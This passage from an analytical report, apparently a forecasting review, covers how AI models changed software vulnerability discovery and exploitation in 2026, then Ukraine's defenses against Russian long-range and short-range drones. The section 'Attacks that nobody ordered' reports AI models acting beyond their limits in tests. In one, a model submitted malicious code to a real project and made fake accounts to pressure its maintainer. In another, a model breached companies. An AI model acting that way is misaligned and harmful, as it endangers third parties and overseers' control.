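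The effect was about 90% when measured against 27 well-known Chinese technology companies. It was about 40% against 26 large companies outside China, and the statistical evidence was weaker. Mosk could follow the second group only through May, because some of its members may have gained access in June. When Mosk reran the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier, the effect disappeared, as expected.

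Anthropic chose to give access to some of the richest and most capable software makers in the world, so the result is limited evidence about other companies. An ordinary company might not have the staff to check and fix what the same model finds.

Mosk found no sign that new discoveries had overwhelmed the programmers who write fixes, though many people had expected them to. Glasswing members took about as long as before to fix the flaws that an outside reporting program sent them, and Linux distributors still usually passed on fixes within a day. But these figures include only flaws that were fixed and published. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month, most of them still unpublished. The group's extra disclosures came to about 470 a month, and at that pace publishing 10,000 flaws would take nearly two years.

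Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, shifted some of their work from Glasswing members' code to other companies' code. A researcher who had worked only on members' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about 2.5 times as many in the code of other companies outside China. Companies without the model therefore got some of the benefit.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

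Mosk also used two public catalogs of flaws that attackers have exploited. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.42% of the Glasswing group's flaws within a month of publication, and that share then fell by 0.92 percentage points relative to the Chinese companies. The share of flaws that attackers were already exploiting on the day of publication fell by about 70%.

Despite the apparent large gain in security, the group published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Before the launch, these made up 1.7% of the roughly 380 flaws it published each month. If the total rises to 830 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.8%. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established" and could rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction.

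A fall in the number of zero-days would be better evidence that defenders are reaching flaws first, but it would be hard to see this early. The group has about four zero-days a month, or 24 in six months, and chance alone could easily move that total to between about 15 and 33. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used in those months. A real drop of a third might therefore not show up yet.

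The Chinese companies are a poor comparison for attacks. When attackers exploit a flaw in a Chinese product, the first public evidence typically appears 175 days after the flaw is published, compared with the same day for Glasswing members. In the window Mosk studied, only eight Chinese flaws had a known attack within three months, compared with 59 in the Glasswing group. The comparison with large companies outside China does not have this problem. In that comparison, the share of flaws exploited within three months also fell by about two thirds, while the number exploited stayed the same.

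Mosk's results also suggest that attackers have limited capacity. Compared with the large non-Chinese companies, the number of flaws with publicly available attack code grew about as fast as the total number of flaws, and a standard scoring system rated the new flaws as likely to attract attacks as the old ones. Yet attackers did not exploit more flaws. This fits the premise of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that attackers already have more flaws than they can use. If so, removing flaws that nobody was going to exploit does little for security in the short run, and anything that increases attackers' capacity matters a great deal.

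Attackers did not have Mythos Preview during Mosk's study, so the results cover only the case where defenders alone have the stronger model. Mosk could also see when vendors released fixes but not when users installed them.

### More attacks on published flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, covers software from all vendors, and its figures are less encouraging for defenders. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, gives the main ones. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Converting the exploitation counts to monthly rates makes the two periods comparable:

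| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| First exploited later | about 2.6 | about 6.6 |
| Rated high risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |

The total rose by about two thirds, and more than half of the increase came from flaws that attackers first exploited after the flaws were public. Greig (2026) reports that Google's researchers attribute the growth to attackers quickly exploiting high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days." The researchers think attackers may be using AI to study patches and announcements. Better detection could also explain part of the rise, because the counts include only detected attacks.

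Attackers exploited only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026, but a single flaw in a widely used product can expose hundreds of organizations.

Attackers can benefit from flaws that defenders discover. In February, BeyondTrust disclosed a flaw in its remote-access software that an AI research agent from the company Hacktron had found. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days, and five more were doing so within a week. Markovic also notes that half of the flaws Google attributes to AI discovery let an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. Google's researchers think this difference largely reflects where people have used their AI tools.

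Attackers have also begun to find zero-days with AI. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first zero-day exploit that Google believes an attacker developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google may have prevented that by discovering it first.

### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is print-management software that many schools use. Its maker released patches for two serious flaws on August 27, 2026. On August 31 an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, set AI agents to work on the flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, found that the agents broke into a real victim just under four hours later. The main attack began the next day, when hundreds of agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour.

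Published victim counts differ because they measure different things. GreyNoise counted at least 440 PaperCut systems that the attacker got into, belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* reports that the attacker targeted more than 500 systems. SC Media, a security news site, confirms that both companies were describing the same campaign.

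The attacker gained full control of the victim's network at only 12 organizations, less than 3% of the systems it entered. Good defenses explain some of this low rate, and a web firewall stopped the attacker in at least one case. But GreyNoise found that the attacker had not yet followed up on many break-ins, so the 3% does not measure how often internal defenses would have stopped it.

Attackers were exploiting newly patched vulnerabilities on a large scale long before AI. Blackpoint's researchers concluded that the technique was not new and that the AI agents mainly cut the human work of developing the attack and managing hundreds of targets. The agents therefore increased attackers' capacity, which Mosk's results suggest was in short supply. Nobody knows how many systems the same attacker would have reached without AI.

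The agents ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through a coding tool from OpenAI, so the attacker also did not need a restricted model. The agents did not follow their instructions reliably. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise counted 20 of the 440 systems in eight of those countries.

### How long do defenders have?

The patch gap for a typical flaw is much longer than the five days between PaperCut's patches and the main attack. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating company Moody's found a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, only about three weeks less than the 107 days for other flaws. The data date from February 2026, before most of the year's changes.

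If organizations installed a patch at a steady rate, with a median time of 87 days, only about 4% would have it after five days. The real share for PaperCut was probably higher, since many administrators respond quickly to an emergency, but thousands of organizations can't.

Figures for how quickly attackers act are harder to interpret. The best-known series, from Google's incident-response firm Mandiant, measures the average number of days from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives 63 days for 2018, −1 for 2024 and −7 for 2025. Its *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* gives 32 days for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023.

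A mean can be negative because an attack before the patch counts as a negative number of days. Suppose attackers exploit five flaws, three of them 40, 20 and 10 days before the patch and the other two 5 and 30 days after it. The mean is −7 days, even though defenders had some time to patch two of the five.

The mean can also fall without leaving anyone less time to install a patch. If the attackers in this example had secretly used the oldest zero-day for 80 days instead of 40, the mean would drop from −7 to −15, but the time to patch the last two flaws would not change. The mean will fall in the same way if investigators get better at uncovering old break-ins.

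A few late attacks can raise the mean time between a patch and the first exploitation of a flaw. Mandiant studied 60 flaws from 2018 and 2019 and found that attackers had exploited most of them before a patch existed. The mean for 2018 was still 63 days, probably because attackers first exploited a few flaws long after their patches.

Mosk's figures for flaws published between January 2024 and March 2026 use yet another measure, the median time from the day a flaw entered the public register to the day someone first reported an attack.

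| Maker of the software | Median days from publication to first known exploitation |
|---|---|
| Glasswing members | 0 |
| 26 large companies outside China | 6 |
| All other companies | 17 |
| Chinese companies | 175 |

Someone could therefore correctly cite −7, 0, 17 or 175 days for roughly the same years. Definitions of zero-day also differ. Google Threat Intelligence Group uses the term for a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public, while Mosk also counts flaws first exploited on the day of publication.

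The negative mean is weak evidence about AI because most of the fall from 63 days had happened by 2023, before AI models were much use to attackers. In Mandiant's annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) did not consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributed the vast majority of successful break-ins to basic human and organizational failures. Google's count of attacks on published flaws in 2026 is better evidence, because it covers the right period and separates those attacks from zero-days.

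### When both sides speed up

In October, Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026) modeled the race between attackers and defenders in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*. Their model describes a flaw from when a programmer creates it until the defender patches it, and estimates how many times attackers will exploit it in that period.

The model has five main rates:

- New flaws appear at rate γ.
- The defender discovers each flaw at rate δ.
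- The defender patches discovered flaws one at a time at rate μ. Because new flaws keep arriving, the net patching rate is μ − γ.
- Each attacker who is using a flaw draws in others at rate λ.
- Each attacker exploits the flaw and then leaves at rate θ.

The number of attackers therefore grows at rate κ = λ − θ. The expected number of exploits per flaw is finite only if

κ < δ and κ < μ − γ

If the defender has not found a flaw after t days, the number of attackers using it has grown roughly as e^(κt). The chance that a flaw stays undiscovered that long shrinks as e^(−δt). The product of the two, e^((κ−δ)t), shrinks over time only if κ is smaller than δ. Otherwise, the few flaws that stay hidden for a very long time are used by so many attackers that they dominate the average. The same reasoning applies to waiting for a patch.

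In their example, Cosandal and colleagues double the rates that AI would improve for each side. For attackers, these are λ and the rate at which newcomers find the flaw independently. For defenders, they are δ and μ. The last column below uses the same formula but also doubles θ, so attackers finish and move on twice as fast.

| | Baseline | AI doubles both sides' rates | Attackers also leave twice as fast |
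|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker growth (κ) | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Discovery (δ) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Net patching (μ − γ) | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Expected exploits per flaw | 34 | unbounded | about 7 |

In the middle column, equal improvements make the defender much worse off. Attacker growth and net patching are each the difference between two rates, only one of which doubled, so attacker growth rose almost fourfold and net patching rose sixfold. Discovery only doubled, and attackers overtook it.

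The last column shows that the result depends heavily on whether AI also makes attackers finish sooner. If it does, the same equal improvement cuts expected exploits from 34 to about 7. If every rate doubles, including the arrival of new flaws, expected exploits return to 34 because everything happens twice as fast. The example proves that equal gains can hurt defenders, but not that they usually will.

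The threshold also depends on how attackers behave. Cosandal and colleagues tried a second version of the model in which attackers gradually lose interest in a flaw. In that version, the expected number of break-ins stays finite. Neither version limits the number of potential victims. The PaperCut attacker found about 1,000 potential targets on the internet, so it could not have broken into a million, however long it had. In practice, "unbounded" means that attackers would reach most exposed machines.

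Defenders who split a fixed total effort between discovery and patching do best when δ equals μ − γ, and speeding up whichever is already faster helps little. In 2026 AI has greatly sped up discovery at the large software makers, but the 87-day median suggests that installing the fix is the slow step for many of their customers. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model looks more optimistic partly because it leaves out this delay.

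### Small organizations and slow defenders

Schools and other educational organizations accounted for 204 of the 440 systems in the PaperCut campaign, which shows who gets hurt when an attacker can hit everyone running a product. GreyNoise thinks the high share mostly reflects who buys PaperCut, so it is not evidence that the attacker preferred schools.

*An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, from UT Austin's regional security center (RSOC), describes another campaign. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, watched an AI agent do hundreds of hours' worth of target analysis in minutes and attack indiscriminately. Its targets included software that university departments often set up without telling the central computing staff. Such systems used to have some protection because they were unimportant, and a person had to decide they were worth the time.

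Suppose an attack on one company takes $5,000 of skilled labor and one victim in 20 pays. The attacker needs an average payment of $100,000 to break even, which rules out most small businesses. If AI cuts the labor to $100, an average payment of $2,000 is enough. Moody's analysts also expect smaller companies to become worthwhile targets as attacks get cheaper, but they consider large networks particularly exposed too, because those networks have more places to attack.

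Lohn's conclusion that cyber conflict is too varied for a single answer has held up well. Microsoft, with early access to a strong model and automatic updates for its customers, is in a very different position from a school with an unpatched print server. Lohn also warned that layered defenses lose much of their value if attackers speed up and detection doesn't. At one American high school, the PaperCut agents went from first entry to full control of the network in seven minutes. Kutscher reports that in 2025 the median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. A defense that relies on catching intruders on the way in would need to be far quicker than that.

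*Cybersecurity AI* reports live contests in which neither side had a significant advantage once defenders had to keep their services running. Every defender in those contests had an AI agent, but many real organizations have none. The results are therefore decent evidence about companies with good automated defense, and they probably make small schools and clinics look safer than they are.

deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, gives Google's own expectation. Developers will eventually use such models while writing software, and code will become harder to exploit than ever, but first there will be a "critical window of risk" while attackers have the same tools and old software is still in use. The evidence from 2026 fits that view so far, although it says little about how long the window will last. For organizations that never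 update their systems, it may not close at all. Google has since warned that attackers are moving toward autonomous attacks, in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026).

### Attacks that nobody ordered

In 2026 AI models also attacked real systems during tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that in July Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute was running the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, and reported no resulting harm. In September, The Record reported that Google said its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. Moody's also discussed containment failures during testing at OpenAI and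 Anthropic, and knew of no publicly documented campaign by real attackers on a comparable scale. There are too few of these incidents to estimate a rate, but a forecast based only on criminals and governments would miss this source of attacks.

### Cryptography

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* after their models found weaknesses in some cryptography. The companies say these weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks. The statement did not announce a pause in this research, although The New York Times had reported days earlier that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies for one.

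A weakness in an encryption method could matter more than any single software flaw, because a longer key may not be enough to fix it and everyone who uses the method may have to switch to another. Switching can be slow, as Facebook's move to encrypted connections showed. The companies have not published enough detail for outsiders to judge which methods are affected or how badly, so for now a forecaster should treat this as a reason for more uncertainty rather than as a known shift toward attackers.

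AI has also strengthened confidence in cryptography. Some people had long suspected the National Security Agency of hiding a back door in widely used American standards, because the agency had never explained where some of the numbers in them came from. Anthropic reported in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) that an internal Claude model had traced the numbers to an ordinary random number generator in under half an hour, which makes a back door much less plausible.

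## How fast have long-range attack drones been countered in Ukraine?

Ukraine's armed forces regularly report how many long-range attack drones Russia launched and how many they stopped, so there are better counts for the air war than for any contest between hackers and defenders. Ukraine has twice learned to stop most of the original propeller-driven drones. It took about five weeks in 2022, when Russia was launching few of them, and about a year in 2025 and 2026, when Russia was launching thousands a month. Russia began using jet-powered drones in large numbers in July 2026. By early December Ukraine was stopping nearly four in five of those, but too many still got through to call them countered.

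### Small raids, then large ones

The Shahed is an Iranian-designed drone that flies a programmed route for hundreds of miles and explodes on its target. Bondar (2026), a CSIS study, traces its first use to 2019, when Houthi forces in Yemen fired it at Saudi Arabia. Russia received its first Shaheds in mid-August 2022, and Ukrainian troops recovered a wreck on September 13. The drone has a 50-horsepower piston engine and cruises at roughly 180 kilometers per hour, slower than many light aircraft.

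On October 17, 2022, Russia launched 43 long-range attack drones and Ukraine destroyed 37, or 86%, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Zelensky: Russia has used nearly 400 kamikaze drones against Ukraine*. In October 2023, Ukraine destroyed 228 of 243, or 94%, according to Ukrinform's *Russia launched 243 Shahed drones, 24 missiles at Ukraine in Oct*. Russia launched only about eight drones a day that month, so these early rates are weak evidence of how the same defense would do against hundreds a day.

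Russia was meanwhile setting up its own production under a $1.75 billion deal with Iran. By the second half of 2025 it was launching more than 5,000 Shahed-type drones a month, double its pace in 2024, as Kasapoglu, in *Ukraine Military Situation Report*, notes. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, gives the monthly figures:

| 2025 | Launched | Got through | Interception rate |
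|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2,629 | 90 | 97% |
| March | 4,198 | 377 | 91% |
| May | 4,003 | 714 | 82% |
| July | 6,297 | 723 | 89% |
| October | 5,298 | 989 | 81% |
| December | 5,131 | 886 | 83% |

Launches doubled over the year, but the number of drones getting through rose nearly tenfold. Anokhin thinks the main cause was the constant use of so many drones, which wore down Ukraine's air defenses. That may be right over months, but when individual raids are compared, the largest usually had the smallest share of drones get through. On the night of December 26, Russia launched 519 drones and 25 got through, about 5%. In raids of 100 to 200 drones, the share was sometimes 40 to 50%. Large raids contained more decoys and flew deep into the country, while many smaller ones hit cities near the border or the front, where defenders had little time to respond.

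### Jamming and the reply to it

A Shahed navigates by satellite signals, with a backup unit that measures the drone's movement. Jammers drown out the signals or send false ones, and the drone drifts off course. Russia responded with antennas made of several elements. The receiver compares what reaches each element and cancels whatever comes from the direction of a jammer. In general, an antenna with n elements can cancel at most n − 1 jammers, so four elements can cancel up to three and 16 up to 15.

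Anokhin lists the 16-element antennas among the reasons more drones got through in 2025. The antennas made jamming less effective, but a Ukrainian Air Force official cited by Bondar said in early 2026 that jamming could still neutralize nearly half the drones in some night attacks.

Bondar thinks Russia's main strength is that it makes such changes in weeks rather than years. In November 2023, one drone carried a mobile-phone modem in a 3D-printed box taped to its tail. By late 2025, a growing share of drones carried cameras and modems that let operators steer them around defenses in flight. Russia also fitted some with air-to-air missiles, which threaten the aircraft that hunt them.

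### What it costs to stop a drone

Drones that get past the jammers face guns, interceptor drones, aircraft and missiles. Mobile gun teams drive to where they expect the drones to pass and fire machine guns from trucks. Operators steer small, fast interceptor drones into the attackers. Fighters and helicopters can cover a large area quickly, and ground-based missiles protect the most important sites.

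The table uses rounded public price estimates and an assumed number of shots for each method. It sets the price of a propeller-driven Shahed at $50,000, since estimates run from about $20,000 to $80,000. A cost-exchange ratio above 1 means the attacker spends more than the defender.

| Method | Cost per shot | Shots per drone stopped | Defender's cost | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
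| Mobile gun team | A few dollars a round | Several hundred rounds | $2,000 | 25 |
| Interceptor drone | $3,000 | 2 | $6,000 | 8 |
| Laser-guided rocket from an aircraft | $30,000 | 1.5 | $45,000 | 1.1 |
| Short-range air-to-air missile | $500,000 | 1 | $500,000 | 0.1 |
| Medium-range ground-based missile | $1 million | 1 | $1 million | 0.05 |
| Patriot PAC-3 interceptor | $4 million | 1 | $4 million | 0.01 |

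Jamming has no meaningful cost ratio, because one more drone adds almost nothing to the cost of a transmitter that is already running. The table also leaves out pay, radars, trucks and flying hours, so all the ratios make defense look cheaper than it is. Even so, an air-to-air missile costs about 80 times as much as an interceptor drone, a difference far larger than any error in the prices. Ukraine can afford to stop thousands of drones a month only if it stops most of them with the cheap methods.

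### Interceptor drones in the spring of 2026

Ukraine tested interceptor drones in combat in 2025 and began using them on a large scale in 2026. The interception rate rose from 80.2% in December to 90% in March, a month of record Russian attacks (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). The Defense Ministry attributed the increase to new air defense systems and better versions of proven ones.

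*A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that interceptor drones flew nearly 55% more sorties in March than in February, and that by May they had destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types. Russia launched 2,500 long-range drones in the week of May 11 to 17, and then its attacks declined noticeably.

The share of drones that Ukraine stopped fell below 90% in April 2025 and took about eleven months to return to that level. Because launches were rising during the recovery, it is much stronger evidence of effective defense than the 94% rate in 2023. In December 2026 Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, said that propeller-driven Shaheds were no longer a problem and that Ukraine was stopping 95 to 100% of them, depending on the weather.

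### Jet-powered drones

Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones that fly at around 400 kilometers per hour. It launched about 350 of them in June 2026, about 1,500 in July and about 2,800 in August (UNITED24 Media's *Russia Increases Jet-Powered Drone Attacks on Ukraine Eightfold, Launching 2,800 in August* gives the last figure). A propeller-driven drone takes a minute to cross the three kilometers that a gun team might cover, while a jet takes 27 seconds. An interceptor drone flying at 300 kilometers per hour takes two minutes to catch a propeller-driven drone four kilometers ahead, but it cannot catch a jet from behind.

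Faster drones can also be more expensive to stop. If a jet drone costs $100,000, twice as much as a propeller-driven one, and Ukraine has to use a $500,000 air-to-air missile instead of two cheap interceptors, Ukraine's cost of stopping a drone rises about 80-fold. The ratio of the drone's cost to the cost of stopping it falls from 8 to 0.2.

Ukraine's overall rate had already dropped by late August. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) gives 88% for all drones on August 27 and 79% on August 31. "Geran" is Russia's name for its Shahed variants. Combining official figures gives a picture of the months that followed:

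| 2026 | Jets launched per day | Share stopped | Jets getting through per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 91 | 55% | 41 |
| October | about 129 | 66% | about 44 |
| November 22–28 | 161 | 77% | 36 |

Ukraine stopped a much larger share of Russia's long-range attack drones in late November than in September, but the number getting through each day fell by only about an eighth because Russia launched many more. In October, the share stopped rose by 11 percentage points, but the number getting through still increased slightly.

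### Why the recovery took months

Ukraine had some warning. Anokhin reported in early January 2026 that jet drones were appearing more often and that a Ukrainian interceptor called Sting had brought some down. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Defense Forces Destroy 38 of 46 Attack Drones on October 7* (2026) shows a jet drone in an interceptor's sights on May 3, two months before the mass attacks. Russia took about two and a half years to go from testing jet drones to producing 3,000 a month, according to UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000 a Month?* Harasym and colleagues blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

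Ukraine's main problem was having too few interceptors. At the end of August a Ukrainian official said that Ukraine had interceptors that could catch the new drones, but only a few hundred when it needed thousands. Sources in the defense industry expected a counter within a month. They were nearly right about the first working weapons, since President Zelensky announced on September 29 that Ukraine had deployed dedicated interceptors for jets. One model flies at 600 kilometers per hour, fast enough to catch a jet four kilometers ahead in just over a minute. But Kyrylo Budanov, the head of Zelensky's office, said mass production would be the hard part, and the average interception rate for October was still only 66%.

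News of record interceptions made the recovery look faster than it was. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jet-powered Shahed drones (84%) in twelve hours on September 30. On October 7 it stopped 38 of 46 (about 83%), but with so few drones, chance alone could put the rate anywhere from about 70% to about 90%. A forecaster who relied on those two raids would have dated the recovery about two months too early.

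In Fenbert (2026), *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, Drapatyi credits F-16s with 40% of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine shoots down and says that air-to-air missiles are in short supply. At an interception rate of 80%, F-16s stop 32 of every 100 jet-powered drones launched. If the F-16s ran out of missiles and nothing replaced them, 52 would get through instead of 20.

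The aircraft are also expensive to use. If they accounted for 40 percent of the 871 jets that Ukraine stopped between November 22 and 28, they stopped about 350. At one $500,000 missile per jet, that would cost about $175 million, while all 1,126 jets that Russia launched that week would have cost it about $113 million at $100,000 each. Ukraine's actual cost is probably lower, because pilots can also use cheaper guided rockets and cannon.

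The V-1 flew at about 600 kilometers per hour, but Britain countered it faster than Ukraine has countered Russia's long-range drones because Britain could concentrate its guns on one stretch of coast. Russia can attack from several directions and change routes every night, so Ukraine has to spread its defenses over a very large country. Russia can also keep improving its drones, while the V-1 flew in much the same way throughout the summer of 1944.

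Russia may already be adapting again. *Silent final approach may let Russian jet drones slip past* (Vivdych, 2026) reports an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, that jet drones making a silent final approach may evade some of the microphones Ukraine uses to detect drones. Restrictions on American satellite services in October exposed another weakness, Ukraine's dependence on those services for interceptions (*Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress*, Euronews, 2026).

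Ukraine has roughly halved the success rate of jet-powered drones since September, but Russia has not found them too costly to keep using, so the countermeasure lag is more than five months and still growing. Zelensky says Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions next year.

### One week in November

A single overall interception rate can conceal substantial differences between drone types, as it did in the week of November 22 to 28. Центр журналистских расследований's *На этой неделе ПВО обезвредила 83% дронов РФ, которые атаковали Украину* (2026) reports figures from Ukraine's General Staff, and Vivdych's *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (2026) calculates how many drones of each type got through.

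| | Launched | Stopped | Interception rate | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-powered | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | 255 |
| All other types | about 785 | about 715 | 91% | about 70 |
| Total | about 1,910 | about 1,585 | 83% | about 325 |

Jet-powered drones made up 59% of the launches but 78% of the drones that got through. A jet was two and a half times as likely to get through as a drone of another type. If Ukraine had stopped jets as often as the other types, about 170 drones would have got through instead of 325.

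Despite the spring's progress, the overall rate of 83% is the same as in December 2025, before Ukraine scaled up its interceptor drones. The defense against propeller-driven drones was much better than a year earlier, but Russia had switched most of its attack to a type that those defenses stop less often. A forecaster watching only the overall rate would have missed both changes.

The next week, Russia launched more than 1,750 drones, over two thirds of them jets, and Ukraine stopped over 900 of the jets, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони за тиждень знешкодили понад 900 реактивних «Шахедів»* (2026). These figures again imply that Ukraine stopped about 77% of the jets, slightly below the "at least 80%" that Drapatyi claimed on December 6.

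### Decoys and jammed drones

Many of the drones Russia launches are decoys meant to draw fire. Anokhin estimates that decoys made up about 40% of launches in the last quarter of 2025. Russia launched 5,131 drones in December, including 3,065 strike drones, and 886 of the 5,131 got through. If all 886 were strike drones, Ukraine stopped 71% of strike drones, compared with 83% of all drones. The true rate for strike drones lies between the two, because some decoys also get through.

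The problem remained in October 2026. Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 4,455 kills of propeller-driven Shaheds, decoys and Gerberas, which are cheap foam drones that often serve as decoys. Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) counts only Shaheds, and subtracting the 2,688 jet-powered ones leaves about 2,170 with propellers. So about half of the 4,455 kills were Gerberas or decoys. Shooting these down still matters because operators cannot always tell them apart from strike drones, but it prevents much less damage.

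Ukrainian totals also include drones that went off course after jamming. A jammed drone may crash in a field or hit a house, and nobody can check every one. In Anokhin's table, hits and interceptions add up exactly to launches every month, so any drone that Ukraine did not count as stopped counts as a hit, even if it broke down on the way or missed.

### Official sources

Nearly all of these numbers come from the Ukrainian state, and its agencies disagree. Zelensky said Ukraine stopped about 55% (about 1,500) of the 2,730 jets launched in September. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026) gives 1,935, which would be 71%. The lower figure fits the rates reported in October better, but if the higher one is correct, the apparent recovery that autumn was much smaller.

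Estimates for propeller-driven drones also vary. Zelensky gave an average of 70% for standard drones in large attacks in late September, and the Armed Forces gave 89% for October. Drapatyi's 95 to 100% in December probably excludes the decoys and Gerberas that the General Staff included in its 91%. Ukrainian officials have reason to exaggerate to reassure the public, but also to be frank about failures because they need allies to send missiles. Trends within one agency's reports are therefore more reliable than comparisons between agencies.

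Independent analysts mostly rework the same reports. Owl Insight (2026), in *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia*, added up the Air Force's nightly reports for November and found that Ukraine stopped 2,062 of 2,809 jet-powered drones, or 73%, which fits the rising trend. Russia's Defense Ministry says it shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November but does not say how many Ukraine launched, so the interception rate can't be calculated from its figures. Owl Insight also thinks the ministry manipulates them.

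### Damage per drone

The number of drones that get through also doesn't measure how much damage they do. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. X* reports that in October 2025 Russia launched 6% fewer drones than in September but many more missiles, and the destruction was the most extensive of the year up to then. The targets matter too, since a drone that hits a power station in winter does far more harm than one that hits an empty warehouse.

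Jet drones can also add to the damage that missiles do. *Fewer targets, more waves* (Vivdych, 2026) reports the Institute for the Study of War's view that Russia can rely on jet drones to reach more targets, which partly frees it to concentrate its missiles on fewer targets. Ukraine has few interceptors for ballistic missiles, so drones and missiles strain different parts of its defense at the same time.

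Even drones that Ukraine shoots down can disrupt a city. In late August Russia sent jet-powered drones toward Kyiv in groups of three or four, sometimes ten, about every half hour. On August 27 the city had 13 air-raid alerts lasting 15 hours in total, and shops had to close several times a day.

The number of civilians killed in October 2026 was 95% higher than a year earlier, according to the United Nations. The number of strike drones that got through rose by at least 63% over the same period, from no more than 989 to about 1,600. But missiles, glide bombs and front-line drones also killed many people, so we can't tell from the death toll how much of the increase in deaths came from jets.

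### The Middle East

Iran used the same kind of drone against American and Gulf forces in the 2026 war, and Bondar records that the United States used its own low-cost version, LUCAS, for the first time. This war is only loosely comparable to Ukraine, because a Shahed can cross 250 kilometers of the Gulf in under an hour and a half, and the Gulf states had bought expensive missiles and fighters rather than thousands of interceptor drones. At the prices above, they would have spent $500,000 to $1 million to stop each drone.

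Ukraine needed about a year to build cheap defenses against mass attacks by propeller-driven drones, partly because nobody had done it before. A Gulf state can now buy interceptor drones and copy Ukrainian methods, so it should need less time. It would not have this advantage against jet-powered drones, because Ukraine is still working out how to stop them cheaply.

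## Does autonomy make short-range drones harder to stop?

Autonomy has made short-range drones harder to jam, but no harder to shoot down or catch in a net. A Shahed flies a programmed route to a building. The small drones that armies use near the front hit trucks, guns and individual soldiers, which can move, so a person usually has to steer them. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which have four propellers, carry up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive and send video from their camera to the pilot's goggles. Their weak point is the radio link to the pilot, which both armies in Ukraine have spent years learning to cut or do without.

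### Jamming

A pilot needs video from the drone and has to send steering commands back. A jammer drowns out one or both signals with noise. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer near the target has a large advantage over a distant pilot. If the pilot is 10 kilometers from the drone and a jammer of the same strength is 250 meters from it, the jammer is 40 times closer, and its noise reaches the drone 1,600 times as strong as the pilot's commands. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment out to 200 or 300 meters, and larger ones that cover wide areas.

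Jamming was widespread by 2023. The British research institute RUSI estimated that Russia had at least one major jamming system for every 10 kilometers of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, though not all of them to jamming.

*I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), by the Slovak volunteer Jakub Jajcay, reports a count he kept for one Ukrainian FPV team during six months in 2024 and 2025. Of the team's sorties, 43% hit the intended target and exploded. Enemy jamming brought down 31%, unannounced Ukrainian jamming about 3%, and interference from other drones at least 3%. The hit rate falls to 20 to 30% if it includes missions the team declined because of weather, technical faults or jamming. The figures come from one team in one of the sectors with the heaviest fighting,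 but they include the failures that strike videos leave out.

### Changing frequencies

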